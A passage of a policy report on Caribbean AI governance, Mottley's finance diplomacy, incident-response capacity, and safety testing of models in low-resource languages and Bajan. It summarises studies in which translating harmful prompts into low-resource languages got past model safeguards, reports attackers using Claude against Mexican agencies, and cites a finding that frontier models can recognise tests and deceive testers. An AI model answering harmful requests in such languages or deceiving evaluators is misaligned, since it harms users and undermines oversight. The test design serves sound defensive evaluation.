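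The plan has had three versions. The first, in 2022, called for emergency money from the IMF, another $1 trillion in lending by development banks, and a new way of using private capital for climate projects and reconstruction. Guterres and Mottley presented the second together in April 2023, more than three years before they shared a platform on AI. This version added demands on debt relief, trade and how the lending institutions are run.

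Mottley launched the third version in September 2024 and summed it up for the General Assembly in three principles. Governments should change the rules and management of international finance, protect vulnerable economies from shocks by dealing with debt and shortages of cash, and increase funding for resilience. Part of that funding would come from passing on special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to its members.

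Several of these ideas became policy, at least in part. The IMF set up a Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which lends to vulnerable middle-income countries as well as poor ones. Mottley told the General Assembly in 2023 that its loans run for 20 years, with no repayments for the first ten and a half. The IMF's board approved the trust in April 2022, three months before the meeting in Bridgetown, so she cannot take all the credit, though she had already been pressing for this kind of help.

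Her influence is easier to see in debt pause clauses, which let a borrower suspend repayments after a disaster. Barbados included such clauses in its bonds when it restructured its debt in 2018 and 2019. The World Bank announced in June 2023 that it would offer them on new loans. That September, Mottley asked for the clauses to cover existing loans too, and the bank later made this change for small states.

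Other gains were partial. In 2024 the World Bank let Barbados borrow again, after stopping ordinary lending to it in the early 1990s because the country was too well off. In October 2024 the IMF cut the surcharges it adds to large loans, but Mottley had wanted it to abolish them. The World Bank was also developing 50-year loans for vulnerable countries, but she objected that only climate projects involving more than one country would qualify.

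Mottley had made little progress on changing who qualifies for cheap loans. Lenders still relied largely on average income, which puts Barbados among the rich countries. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that this was like using a blood pressure reading from two years ago to predict a heart attack tonight. A single storm can destroy much of an island's economy in a day, whatever its income was before. She conceded that she had not yet won this argument.

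She was also still campaigning for small, regular levies on industries such as shipping, aviation, and oil and gas. She gave the example of a one per cent charge on global shipping, which she valued at $7 trillion a year, to raise $70 billion annually. At COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey, she again focused on the shortage of money. "Pledges are not payments," she told other leaders on 11 November 2026, according to *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline* (Williams, 2026).

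COP31 collapsed on 22 November, the day before the AI summit, after countries disagreed over whether to mention fossil fuels. Mottley returned to the levy in Bridgetown. She told reporters that nine oil and gas companies had made $95 billion in the first quarter of the year, and compared ten per cent of that sum with the $20 million that Nepal had received from the UN's loss and damage fund after a disaster. The $95 billion was actually Guterres's total for a more recent quarter, and Nepal had secured a second $20 million from the same fund. Even with these corrections, the gap between profits and aid is enormous.

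### The Climate Vulnerable Forum

The Climate Vulnerable Forum is a group of developing countries that face severe harm from climate change. It began in the Maldives in 2009 with 11 members, and its finance ministers work together as the V20, which was named when they numbered 20. Barbados began a term as chair lasting until 2026 when it took over from Ghana in September 2024. The group has grown from 68 members to 77 since then. Some members are large, including Bangladesh and Ethiopia, which each have more than 100 million people.

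The chair gives Mottley a reason to speak for countries well beyond the Caribbean. The group's members make up about 40 per cent of the UN General Assembly. If all of them backed a common standard on AI, they would pass Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of states.

The Forum's members did not join to discuss AI, however. Mottley's announced priorities for the Barbadian term were the climate crisis, its effects on health, and debt. Some members want to attract data centres, while others have barely begun to use AI. Her authority to speak for them on AI is therefore weak, but it would be much stronger if the Forum adopted a position before Barbados hands over the chair.

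### How far the method carries over to AI

In her work on finance, Mottley gathers experts in Barbados, turns a general complaint into specific requests and names the result after her capital. She then recruits more powerful leaders. President Macron held a summit on financing in Paris in 2023, for example, and President William Ruto of Kenya followed with an African climate summit that September. By 2024 many groups had issued declarations, and she estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the content was the same. She proposed that the groups agree on the common part and then work on the rest. She said her own role was to "keep making noise".

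Much of this applies directly to AI. The AI summit also produced a text named after Bridgetown, and Macron took part again, by video. Mottley's proposal to combine overlapping declarations would suit AI too, since the Finnish and Norwegian call, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown Call to Action all appeared within a few months.

The debt pause clause is the most useful precedent. Barbados put the clause into its own contracts first, so lenders could see how it worked before anyone asked them to adopt it widely. It could do the same with AI, without a treaty, by requiring an emergency cut-off in the government's contracts for AI systems and then offering the wording to its neighbours. But the debt clause came out of a restructuring in which creditors had a strong reason to settle, whereas an AI company can do without Barbados as a customer.

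Her experience with lenders also helps explain why she wants countries to use AI on their own terms. For years, Barbados could get cheap World Bank money only as an exception. Mottley suggested in 2024 that such exceptions depend on politics, and that she had learned this when she refused to recognise Juan Guaidó, whom the United States supported as president of Venezuela. A country that relies on a foreign company for its AI is in a similar position, because the company or the government that regulates it may withdraw access for reasons unrelated to the customer.

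Her method is weakest where it depends on institutions. Barbados is a member of the IMF and the World Bank, whose boards can create a new loan or change a clause for every borrower at once. It has no such standing at private AI companies, and no international body can instruct all of them. The moral case is also less settled than it is for climate change. Scientists can estimate how much each country has contributed to global warming, and Barbados's share is below 0.01 per cent. Nobody can yet divide responsibility for AI harm that way, and much of the harm that worries Mottley has not happened.

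Even in finance, where conditions suited her better, the lenders changed their products more readily than their rules about who qualifies. If AI follows the same pattern, small states can expect training, computing power and better contract terms well before they get any influence over which models companies build. They also have less time to negotiate over AI. The World Bank took about a year to offer the pause clause after the first Bridgetown meeting, which is quick for a development bank, but AI companies replace their leading models in that time.

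## The gap between AI risks and the capacity to manage them

### What the gap is

The capacity gap is the difference between the AI risks a country faces and its ability to test systems, detect incidents and respond. The phrase has a precedent in cybersecurity, where Dubois and Tatar argued in *Mitigating Global Cyber Risk Through Bridging the National Incident Response Capacity Gap* that attacks cross borders so easily that no country is safe until every other country is secure or can defend itself. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, applied the same reasoning to AI three days before the summit. Global Issues reported him saying that a couple of places may develop the models, but the risk can travel anywhere.

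Risk and capacity have no common unit, so the gap between them cannot be calculated by subtracting one from the other. It is more useful to ask specific questions, such as how many hours would pass before anyone noticed that an AI agent had got into the Barbadian tax authority's network on a Saturday night, and who would remove it.

The capacity gap differs from the digital divide, which is a lack of access to electricity, internet connections, devices and AI tools. Improving access can widen the capacity gap. For example, a ministry that gives every clerk a chatbot also creates new ways for confidential records to leak. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, warned that access was outpacing formal guidance and that "shadow AI", the unapproved use of AI tools at work, was a growing risk.

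Countries with little AI are less exposed to some of its dangers. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. Having little AI does not protect a country from cyberattacks in the same way, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that has none.

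A lack of laws and a lack of capacity to enforce them are separate problems. A law requiring every AI system to pass a safety test achieves nothing if nobody in the country can run the test. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that rules protect nobody in practice if a country lacks the capacity to enforce them. Skilled staff also need legal backing, since without it a bank can refuse to show them its records.

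### The parts of capacity

Dealing with the summit's example, an AI agent breaking into a Barbadian bank, involves six kinds of capacity: skilled staff, incident detection and response, computing power for tests, access to models, legal powers, and advance warning from developers.

Skilled staff come first because every other part depends on them. Investigators need to know how the bank's network operates and how AI agents behave, and few people know both. Officials who buy AI for the government need some of the same knowledge, or they must rely on the seller's description of the product.

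The second part is an incident response team, a standing group that detects, contains and helps repair security breaches. It isolates infected machines, preserves evidence, closes the route the attacker used and restores data from backups. A national team also warns other banks to look for the same intruder. The team has to move quickly. The World Bank reported that AI can cut the time needed to find an unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes. A team that works only office hours could miss an attack that starts and finishes over a weekend.

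Compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, is unlikely to be the first thing a Barbadian team runs short of when testing AI systems before a bank or ministry uses them. Testing takes far less compute than training. The team can test a commercial model over the internet, on the developer's machines, for the price of using it. To run a large open model privately, it needs at least one powerful server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and much less to rent for a week.

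Access to the model is harder to buy. An ordinary customer can try a finished product, but testers may need a version without its usual safeguards, preferably before release, to find out what the model could do in a criminal's hands. Britain's AI Security Institute gets such access through agreements with developers, but no developer has to offer Barbados the same. Defenders also need the models. A United Nations notice for a roundtable convened by France and the Paris Peace Forum said states have to assess a fast-moving threat while using the same models for defence.

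The World Bank warns that geopolitics could restrict even ordinary access and that companies may release fewer open models. The share of newly released "notable" models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

Legal powers let officials make the bank report the break-in, demand records from the AI supplier and punish either for hiding evidence. Deciding who pays for the damage requires separate liability rules.

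The last part is advance warning. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model, or a flaw in widely used software, can tell defenders before criminals find out. A warning's value depends on how early it comes and whether the recipients can act on it.

A country does not need all six at home. Most of the large banks in Barbados belong to Canadian or Trinidadian groups, so security staff in Toronto or Port of Spain may be the first to respond to a break-in. Public hospitals and small hotels have no parent company to call. The gap in Barbados is therefore probably widest in public services and small businesses, not in the bank that the summit discussed.

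Part of the gap exists in every country. The Scientific Panel's July warning about lagging safeguards applies to the United States and Britain as much as to Barbados. Better training for Barbadian responders would help the country catch up with richer ones, but it would not fix unsafe models.

### Five hundred teams and six countries

To illustrate the gap, Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026*, saying that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had only six. In the report, high-income countries host more than 500 teams, but six is the number of low-income countries with a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association of such teams, not the number of teams in those countries.

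The World Bank classified 87 economies as high-income and 25 as low-income for its 2026 financial year. Its July 2026 update, described in *Who moves up and why?* (World Bank, 2026), moved Togo out of the low-income group and added no economies to the high-income group. That leaves 87 high-income and 24 low-income economies, assuming that Ethiopia, which the bank had temporarily left unclassified, has not rejoined the low-income group.

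The 87 high-income economies have 500 teams, an average of almost six each. Six of the 24 low-income countries have at least one member team, and the other 18 have none. Gill's version suggests a ratio of 83 to one. If each of the six countries has a single team, the ratio per economy is about 23 to one, and it is lower if some have several. The corrected gap is much smaller but still very large.

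The numbers are also getting old. The World Bank took them from its earlier note on incident response, *Digital First Responders* (Guyot Dasnieres De Salins and Collett, 2024). FIRST has since grown to more than 820 member teams, TelcoNews Australia's *Incident Response stories* reported in January 2026. World Bank (2025) cites FIRST's 2024 count for Africa, which found at least one working team in five of 22 countries in western and central Africa and ten of 26 in eastern and southern Africa. That is 15 of 48 countries, or just under a third.

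Membership is an imperfect sign that a team exists. FIRST charges fees and expects existing members to sponsor a newcomer, so a small national team might do useful work for years without joining. The high-income total, by contrast, can overstate the help available to other organisations. The UK government's *Commonwealth nCSIRT Capacity Building Programme self help guide* explains that both governments and private organisations run response teams, and a software company's team has no duty to help a nearby hospital.

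A count also gives a team of three people the same weight as one of 300. Specialists assess quality separately, for example with the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, which the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise lists among the terms in its report *CSIRTs in Low Income Countries*. The model covers a team's authority, staff, tools and procedures, but even a team that scores well on all four may never have tested an AI system. Gill's figure is good evidence of unequal cyber defence, which is one part of AI capacity, but it provides very little evidence about the other five.

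### A high-income country with few people

Barbados kept its high-income status in the July update, so in Gill's comparison it belongs to the group of countries that together have 500 teams. So do its fellow CARICOM members Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Guyana, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago. The average of six teams per economy is a poor guide to how many these countries have, because the United States and Japan have dozens each.

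Barbados has a small population but needs much of the same expertise as a larger country. Software used by 280,000 people can have as many flaws as the same software used by 69 million, and someone has to understand it in either case. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff need holidays.

Suppose such a team costs $2 million a year, including equipment and training. That is about $7 per Barbadian, but 3 cents per person in Britain and less than a cent per American.

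A shortage of people explains the gap better than a lack of political will. A sceptic could reasonably suspect the latter, because the whole bill would be an affordable seven dollars a head, or about 0.03 per cent of the Barbadian economy. But Barbados has few specialists, and foreign employers can hire them remotely or persuade them to emigrate. If two members of a ten-person team leave, the country loses a fifth of its capacity. A small team also sees fewer serious attacks, so it gains experience slowly.

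Ghana became a regional leader in cybersecurity between 2014 and 2023, which would have been hard to predict from its income alone. It is much poorer than Barbados but has more than 30 million people. During those years, with World Bank support, its government adopted a national cybersecurity plan, set up a cybersecurity authority and strengthened its response team.

Small countries can also manage cyber risks. Iceland, with about 390,000 people, has a national response team, and Estonia, with about 1.4 million, built a strong reputation for cyber defence after a wave of attacks in 2007. Both belong to NATO and exchange information with wealthy neighbours. Their experience suggests that a small population is a serious handicap mainly for countries without capable partners nearby.

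International indices are of little help in judging Barbados's capacity to manage AI risks. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, which combines dozens of indicators, such as digital infrastructure and whether a country has an AI strategy. It has mainly measured whether governments are ready to use AI in public services. A government could improve its ranking by adopting AI faster than it learns to control the technology, which would widen the gap between the risks and its capacity to manage them.

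The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is more relevant. National contacts collected information about their countries' cybersecurity commitments, and the agency weighted the answers and sorted countries into tiers. The index covers laws, technical bodies, national organisation, training and international cooperation. A government scores higher for having an agency or a plan, but the index does not test how well either works in an attack. Answering the questionnaire also adds work for a small civil service. A Barbadian exercise in which officials had to restore a ministry's systems from backups would provide better evidence than a place in either index.

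### Laws, policies and attacks in Barbados

Barbados already has laws that address some AI risks. Its Data Protection Act of 2019, most of which took effect in March 2021, closely follows the European Union's data protection regulation. It requires organisations to report serious data breaches, gives people rights concerning fully automated decisions, and has a commissioner to supervise compliance. The Computer Misuse Act of 2005 makes hacking a crime.

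In 2024 the government introduced a Cybercrime Bill to replace the 2005 act. Critics objected that its restrictions on messages causing annoyance or embarrassment could punish ordinary political speech, and a parliamentary committee took public submissions. The dispute is relevant to AI because investigators can use the same powers to seize data from journalists as from attackers.

Mottley has favoured a single regional AI policy since at least May 2025. UNESCO's 2021 AI policy roadmap had already given the Caribbean a broad outline, but it only makes recommendations. A data protection commissioner could ask how an AI system uses personal information, but finding out whether the system would help someone attack a power station takes different skills.

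Hackers have already attacked public bodies in Barbados. In December 2022 a cyberattack on the Queen Elizabeth Hospital, the main public hospital, forced staff to disconnect systems and work on paper. In October 2024 a hacker offered to sell a large collection of data taken from the Barbados Revenue Authority, including vehicle registration records. No public evidence links frontier AI to either attack, but the attacks suggest that some public bodies were vulnerable to older methods, which AI makes cheaper.

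According to the *World Development Report 2026*, hackers used Anthropic's model Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has more than 400 times as many people as Barbados and far more security staff. A Barbadian agency with the same kind of records would be less valuable to hackers, but AI reduces the effort it takes to attack small targets.

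Costa Rica, with about five million people, is a closer comparison. Its government declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt data and demand payment to release it. Foreign governments and companies helped with the recovery, and the United States later promised $25 million to strengthen the country's defences. A small state can get foreign help after a disaster, but the experts arrive after the damage has begun.

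Some Barbadians wanted the summit to focus on these domestic problems. In his Barbados Today column, Robert Chase took the AI developers' warnings seriously but wrote that his thoughts were "closer to home". Mottley's remark about digitising records is open to a similar criticism. Digitising makes records easier to use and can protect them from fire and damp. It also gives an intruder more to steal, so it adds to capacity only if the government spends on security at the same time.

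Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* reports a broader version of this concern from Christopher Painter, formerly the top US cyber diplomat. He worried that talk of AI could overshadow basics that many developing countries still lack, such as national response teams and trained police. At the same event, the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter argued that an AI divide could turn into a security divide. The two concerns are compatible. For the Barbadian hospital, working backups would probably do more good this year than a laboratory for testing frontier models, and the people who maintain those backups could later help staff the laboratory.

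### Sharing capacity across the Caribbean

Sharing the high fixed cost is the obvious solution. CARICOM's members other than Haiti have about seven million people, so if they paid for the same $2 million team together, it would cost each resident less than 30 cents instead of the $7 that Barbadians would pay alone. Caribbean governments have shared the cost of disaster insurance through a common fund since 2007, because one hurricane can ruin an island but seldom hits all of them.

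Dickon Mitchell, Grenada's prime minister, leads on science and technology among CARICOM's heads of government. In June 2026 he told the region's technology ministers that no member state could manage the digital transition alone, CARICOM (2026) reported. He pointed to closer cooperation on cybersecurity and to the region's 2025–2030 Strategic Framework for Digital Resilience, and he wanted governments to move from discussing policy to producing measurable results.

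CARICOM's leaders held their 51st regular meeting in Gros Islet, Saint Lucia, from 5 to 8 July, according to the Government of Belize Press Office's *Belize Participates in the 51st Regular Meeting of the Conference* (2026). Verum Signal, citing the meeting's official communiqué, reports that they agreed to establish a Blue-Ribbon Commission on AI, a panel of eminent people, to advise on AI policy. In the answer Verum Signal quotes from Bridgetown more than four months later, Mottley did not name the commission's members or give a budget or deadline.

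The commission can only advise. If it recommends common safety tests or a regional response team, each government will still have to pass its own laws and find the money.

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body based in Trinidad, is working on the same problem. It held the first Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Forum on 23 and 24 July with the University of the West Indies and the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre, a research body. The Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the union's case for a structured regional framework. Its deputy secretary-general, Nigel Cassimire, asked for standards that suit the region's scale, ways to keep trained people in the Caribbean, and finance to turn pilot projects into lasting services.

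A report by the Caribbean AI Task Force, with recommendations for regional policy, was also launched at the forum. Craig Ramlal, who chairs the task force, argued that countries with small markets could work together to develop common policies and protect their data. This work is further along than the commission's because there is already a report to act on, but in July the union was still arguing that the region needed a framework.

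The commission could save time by starting from the task force's recommendations. Otherwise, the same few experts may have to give the same advice twice.

Caribbean states can share some kinds of capacity more easily than others. One regional laboratory could test a model for every government, including in the region's languages and conditions. A regional office could also draft contracts and analyse warnings from developers. Emergency response is harder to pool because someone has to reach the hospital's servers at night, and if the same attack strikes five islands at once, the regional team has to decide which ones to help first. Pooling, like insurance, works best when members need help at different times, but flaws in common software can affect all of them on the same day. A sensible division would put testing and training at the regional level and keep a few responders in each country.

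CARICOM's politics may be the bigger obstacle. Six days before the summit, The Gleaner's *Captain for CARICOM* (2026) reported Mottley's view that the organisation "will not go any further" without a political head, and that its system of rotating the chair every six months was not working. The political scientist Damion Gordon replied the next day, in the same newspaper's *Political head won’t fix CARICOM without public buy-in, says Gordon* (2026), that CARICOM had a crisis of credibility and legitimacy and first had to build solidarity and commitment. Either problem would make it harder for an AI commission to succeed. Technical cooperation can survive weak politics, as the insurance fund has, but a narrow job and a separate budget help.

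### Unequal warning: the cryptography discovery of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI gave an advance warning on 5 December, less than two weeks after the summit. They announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, websites and government services all depend on cryptography, which uses mathematics to keep data secret and prove identity online. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the US government first.

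They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

The US National Security Agency gave some defenders a head start on 2 December, three days before the announcement, when it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move immediately. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

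It is not publicly known how long before the announcement either government learned of the discovery, or whether anyone briefed other American allies, the European Union or Caribbean governments. Barbados may have received a private warning, but nothing published so far indicates that it did.

There is a good argument for telling few people. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. The United States also has the staff to check such a claim, and much of the world's software comes from American companies, which can send the fix to customers everywhere. A Barbadian who updates a phone or browser will benefit without any help from the government in Bridgetown.

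The late warning probably did Barbados little harm this time. Replacing cryptography takes a large organisation months or years, and the replacements had been public since 2024, when the US standards agency published its first post-quantum standards. The harder task for a small state is finding every place where its tax system, identity cards and hospital records use the old methods. An extra week of notice would hardly help a government that had never listed those places.

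If criminals could exploit a flaw at once, countries on the first list would spend that week repairing their systems while the others did not know they had a problem. No international rule governs who is on that list, so a small state depends on the goodwill of a company or a larger government. Membership of FIRST would at least give its responders established contacts abroad. Developers would also find it easier to include a single Caribbean contact point, staffed at all hours and equipped to handle confidential information, than 14 separate governments.

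## Testing AI in local languages and conditions

A model can pass its developer's safety tests and still be unsafe in Barbados, because those tests reflect the people and places the developer had in mind. Similarly, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that AI safety tests share this weakness. Their writers mostly work in English and assume American or British law, and a test rarely reveals harms its writers never thought of.

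### How a safe model becomes unsafe elsewhere

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples, most of them in English. They have few examples in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech, so the model may answer a request in one of these languages that it would refuse in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal representations of translated and locally worded prompts were very similar, but that both were only weakly linked to the patterns associated with safety in English. This correlation does not prove that the weak links cause unsafe answers.

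Mistranslation can also do harm. A model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water had broken as "thrown away water", according to a Gates Foundation report cited in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). A nurse reading that translation might not realise labour was starting.

A fluent model can also get local facts wrong. Barbadians have long dialled 511 for an ambulance, but a model trained largely on American text may tell them to dial 911. Ibuprofen is a common recommendation for a fever in London, but it can worsen bleeding in a patient with dengue. Barbados has allowed abortion on fairly broad grounds since 1983, so an answer based on Texas law would mislead a patient there.

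Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which language models associated different English dialects with stereotypes. An AI health assistant with this fault might give less careful advice to someone who wrote in Bajan, the English-based creole that most Barbadians speak alongside standard English. People would notice this only by comparing its answers to the same question in Bajan and in standard English.

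Barbados cannot easily find out whether a developer has checked for any of this. The Scientific Panel found in July that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*.

### The Scientific Panel's brief

The Panel returned to the subject in its November brief on capacity-building. According to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), the Panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and users could bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages. The Panel recommended developing test sets with native speakers. It also found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that specialised applications have already produced documented benefits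 in health and agriculture.

The UN News report carried by allAfrica listed Caribbean creoles among the languages in which models perform far worse and can be less safe. Guterres used the brief to argue that the summit could help every country test whether AI works safely in local conditions.

The brief carries less scientific weight than the Panel's annual report. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that thematic briefs receive less scrutiny. The brief's finding on languages also depends on the strength of the studies behind it.

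UN News also reported that more than 1,000 of these languages already have "the foundations needed". UNIN's summary does not define the foundations, but two published counts come close to that number. One, *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that over 6,000 of the world's 7,000-plus living languages lack support on mainstream devices and software. That leaves roughly 1,000 with support, such as usable fonts and keyboards. These let people write and store text in their language, and researchers can then collect training data and test prompts.

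The other possible foundation is speech recognition. Meta's Omnilingual ASR transcribes more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong in 78 per cent of them, or about 1,250, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1,600 languages*. Transcription on this scale would make voice services possible and turn recordings into text cheaply. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Expands AI's Vocabulary to 1,600 Languages* reports that only 36 per cent of the low-resource languages reached that accuracy.

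The foundations are more likely to be basic device support, because Stanford HAI describes it as a prerequisite for AI datasets. Either way, they let people start building and testing but do not show that a model already works. Bajan uses the English alphabet, so anyone can type it on an ordinary phone, but it has no standard spelling and little published text.

### What studies have measured

Much of the concern goes back to a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, and the share that got past the model's safeguards rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The 79 per cent includes every prompt that worked in at least one of several languages. In Zulu, the language in which the safeguards failed most often, the figure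 was about 53 per cent.

Gaikwad tested a newer but much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download. He gave it the same 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 to the 375 requests in the other languages, or 9.3 per cent. The count per language ranged from five in Tagalog to eight in Swahili and Bengali. If language made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 770 attempts.

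Requests that came with background text produced 24 unsafe answers out of 125, compared with 11 out of 250 for plain requests. People who ask about their health usually include some background, so short test questions could miss many failures.

The experiment has serious limits. One program translated the prompts, another labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Gaikwad treats the rates as a lower bound because other researchers found that English-centred safety filters did much worse on fully localised prompts. But a grading program that is weak in Yoruba could label safe answers as unsafe, so the true rate might be lower.

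He also dropped 25 requests for copyrighted material, after finding that the model would recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, which made its inability look like good behaviour. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models fixed answers and measuring which answer they assign the higher probability. That method isolates a model's preferences, but a health ministry also needs to know what its patients would read.

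Gaikwad cites two other studies with similar findings. Singhania and colleagues (2025) found up to 195 per cent more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English questions. Those conversations differed from the questions in both language and length, so language may explain only part of the increase. Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) used questions written by 155 African specialists and found that English-centred tests overstated how safe models were in African languages.

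### Caribbean creoles and Bajan

Researchers have done far less work on Caribbean creoles, and most of it measures accuracy. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) tested small and medium-sized models, with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, on writing short stories. All of them wrote coherent English, but most, including some that supposedly supported Haitian Creole, struggled to write more than a few coherent sentences in it. Haitian Creole has about 13 million speakers and far more digital text than neighbouring creoles.

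*Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (Madden, Stone and colleagues, 2025) found that existing systems transcribed Patois songs poorly. The researchers assembled more than 40 hours of hand-transcribed music to train better ones. Singing is harder to transcribe than speech, so their result may exaggerate how hard it is to transcribe an ordinary phone call.

Bajan is missing even from broad collections of translation data such as *Kreyòl-MT* (Shurtz, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41 languages. Most of these are creoles, including those of Jamaica, Trinidad, Guyana and Saint Vincent. No published study appears to have measured how safely or accurately AI models answer in Bajan.

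Results from other creoles may not apply to Bajan. *JamPatoisNLI* (2022) describes Jamaican speech as a range from "Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi" to "I'm eating the food that they gave me." Linguists generally place Bajan closer to English than the deepest Jamaican Patois, so a strong model would probably get the gist of most messages. When it misread one important word, it would still reply confidently, which would make its mistakes harder to spot. Barbadians also switch between Bajan and English mid-sentence, and earlier research found that mixed-language questions produced unsafe answers more often than English ones.

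### A test for a public health assistant

Suppose the Barbadian health ministry wants to offer an assistant that uses a commercial model to answer questions about symptoms, medicines and clinics. To decide which risks to test for, its testing team should first ask nurses, pharmacists and ambulance dispatchers which misunderstandings already hurt people, and only then look at ready-made tests. It should then rank the risks by how likely and serious they are. A missed heart attack, a wrong dose for a child or a careless reply to a suicidal person would rank far above a wrong opening time for a clinic.

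Local speakers would then write prompts for 600 situations. In half of them a bad answer could kill or seriously injure someone, and the rest would be routine. Each situation would have a Bajan version and a standard English version, so the team could see whether the language affected the answers. The writers should work from a description of the situation, because people who translate a finished sentence tend to keep its English phrasing.

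In Caribbean English, "hand" can mean the whole arm and "foot" the whole leg. A man who says his left hand is hurting may be describing a symptom of a heart attack, and someone with a swollen foot may have a blood clot in the leg. People may also call diabetes "sugar" and high blood pressure "pressure". The people who write the test prompts should come from different age groups and parishes, and nobody should correct their spelling. The ministry should keep the prompts private, since a developer could otherwise train on them, deliberately or by accident.

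The team would put each of the 1,200 prompts to the assistant twice, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. For each situation, a clinician would first write what a safe answer must contain, such as an instruction to call an ambulance immediately. Two graders who know Bajan would separately mark each answer as safe, unhelpful but harmless, or dangerous, and a third person would settle disagreements. The graders would also record whether the assistant had interpreted the message correctly, because a misunderstanding and bad medical advice need different fixes. An AI grader could sort the answers first, but only after the team had compared its marks with those of Bajan speakers.

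The ministry should set the pass mark before it sees any results. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent situations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. If an assistant handled all 300 high-risk situations safely in Bajan, the team could therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. With one failure, that upper limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent. This assumes that the test situations resemble those that patients will describe.

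Whether a 1 per cent rate of dangerous answers is acceptable is a medical and political decision. If 1,000 people a year described an emergency to the assistant, ten could get a dangerous answer. The ministry would have to compare that risk with the risk of what people do now, which may be to wait for a nurse, ask a relative or search the internet.

The test should have a separate pass mark for the difference between the languages. Suppose the assistant failed in 12 situations only when prompted in Bajan and in two only when prompted in English. If language made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, so the ministry should treat it as a real gap. It could add a glossary and local emergency numbers to the assistant's instructions, send every report of chest pain to a nurse, or choose another model. It would then need to retest with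 new prompts, since a repair can work for the questions that exposed a fault and fail for similar ones.

Spoken use of AI needs a separate test. González Senosiain (2026), in *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, quotes a speaker at a conference in Accra who said that Ghana's language problem with AI was one of voice, not text. Many Barbadians who speak Bajan write mostly in English, so a phone line would get more Bajan than a website would. The team could record about 100 of the situations with different speakers, some in noisy rooms, and check the transcripts before grading the answers.

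### Testing after launch

Even a good laboratory result justifies only a cautious launch. For the first month, the assistant could serve one public clinic, with a nurse approving each answer before the patient sees it. After a wider launch, the team could review 200 real conversations each month, with personal details removed.

Patients also need an easy way to report a bad answer by speaking Bajan to a person, so that developers hear about failures and can fix them. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news and so miss many harms in remote or marginalised communities.

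Every update needs another test, because a new version may be better on average but worse in Bajan. The team could rerun the 300 high-risk Bajan prompts and keep the old version in use until the new one passes. It should also rerun them every three months, in case the developer has changed the model without notice, and replace some with situations from recent conversations. The prompts should be realistic because, according to Citizen Digital, the Panel found that frontier models can recognise a test and deceive the people running it. The monthly review of real conversations offers some protection against this.

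### Staff and computing power

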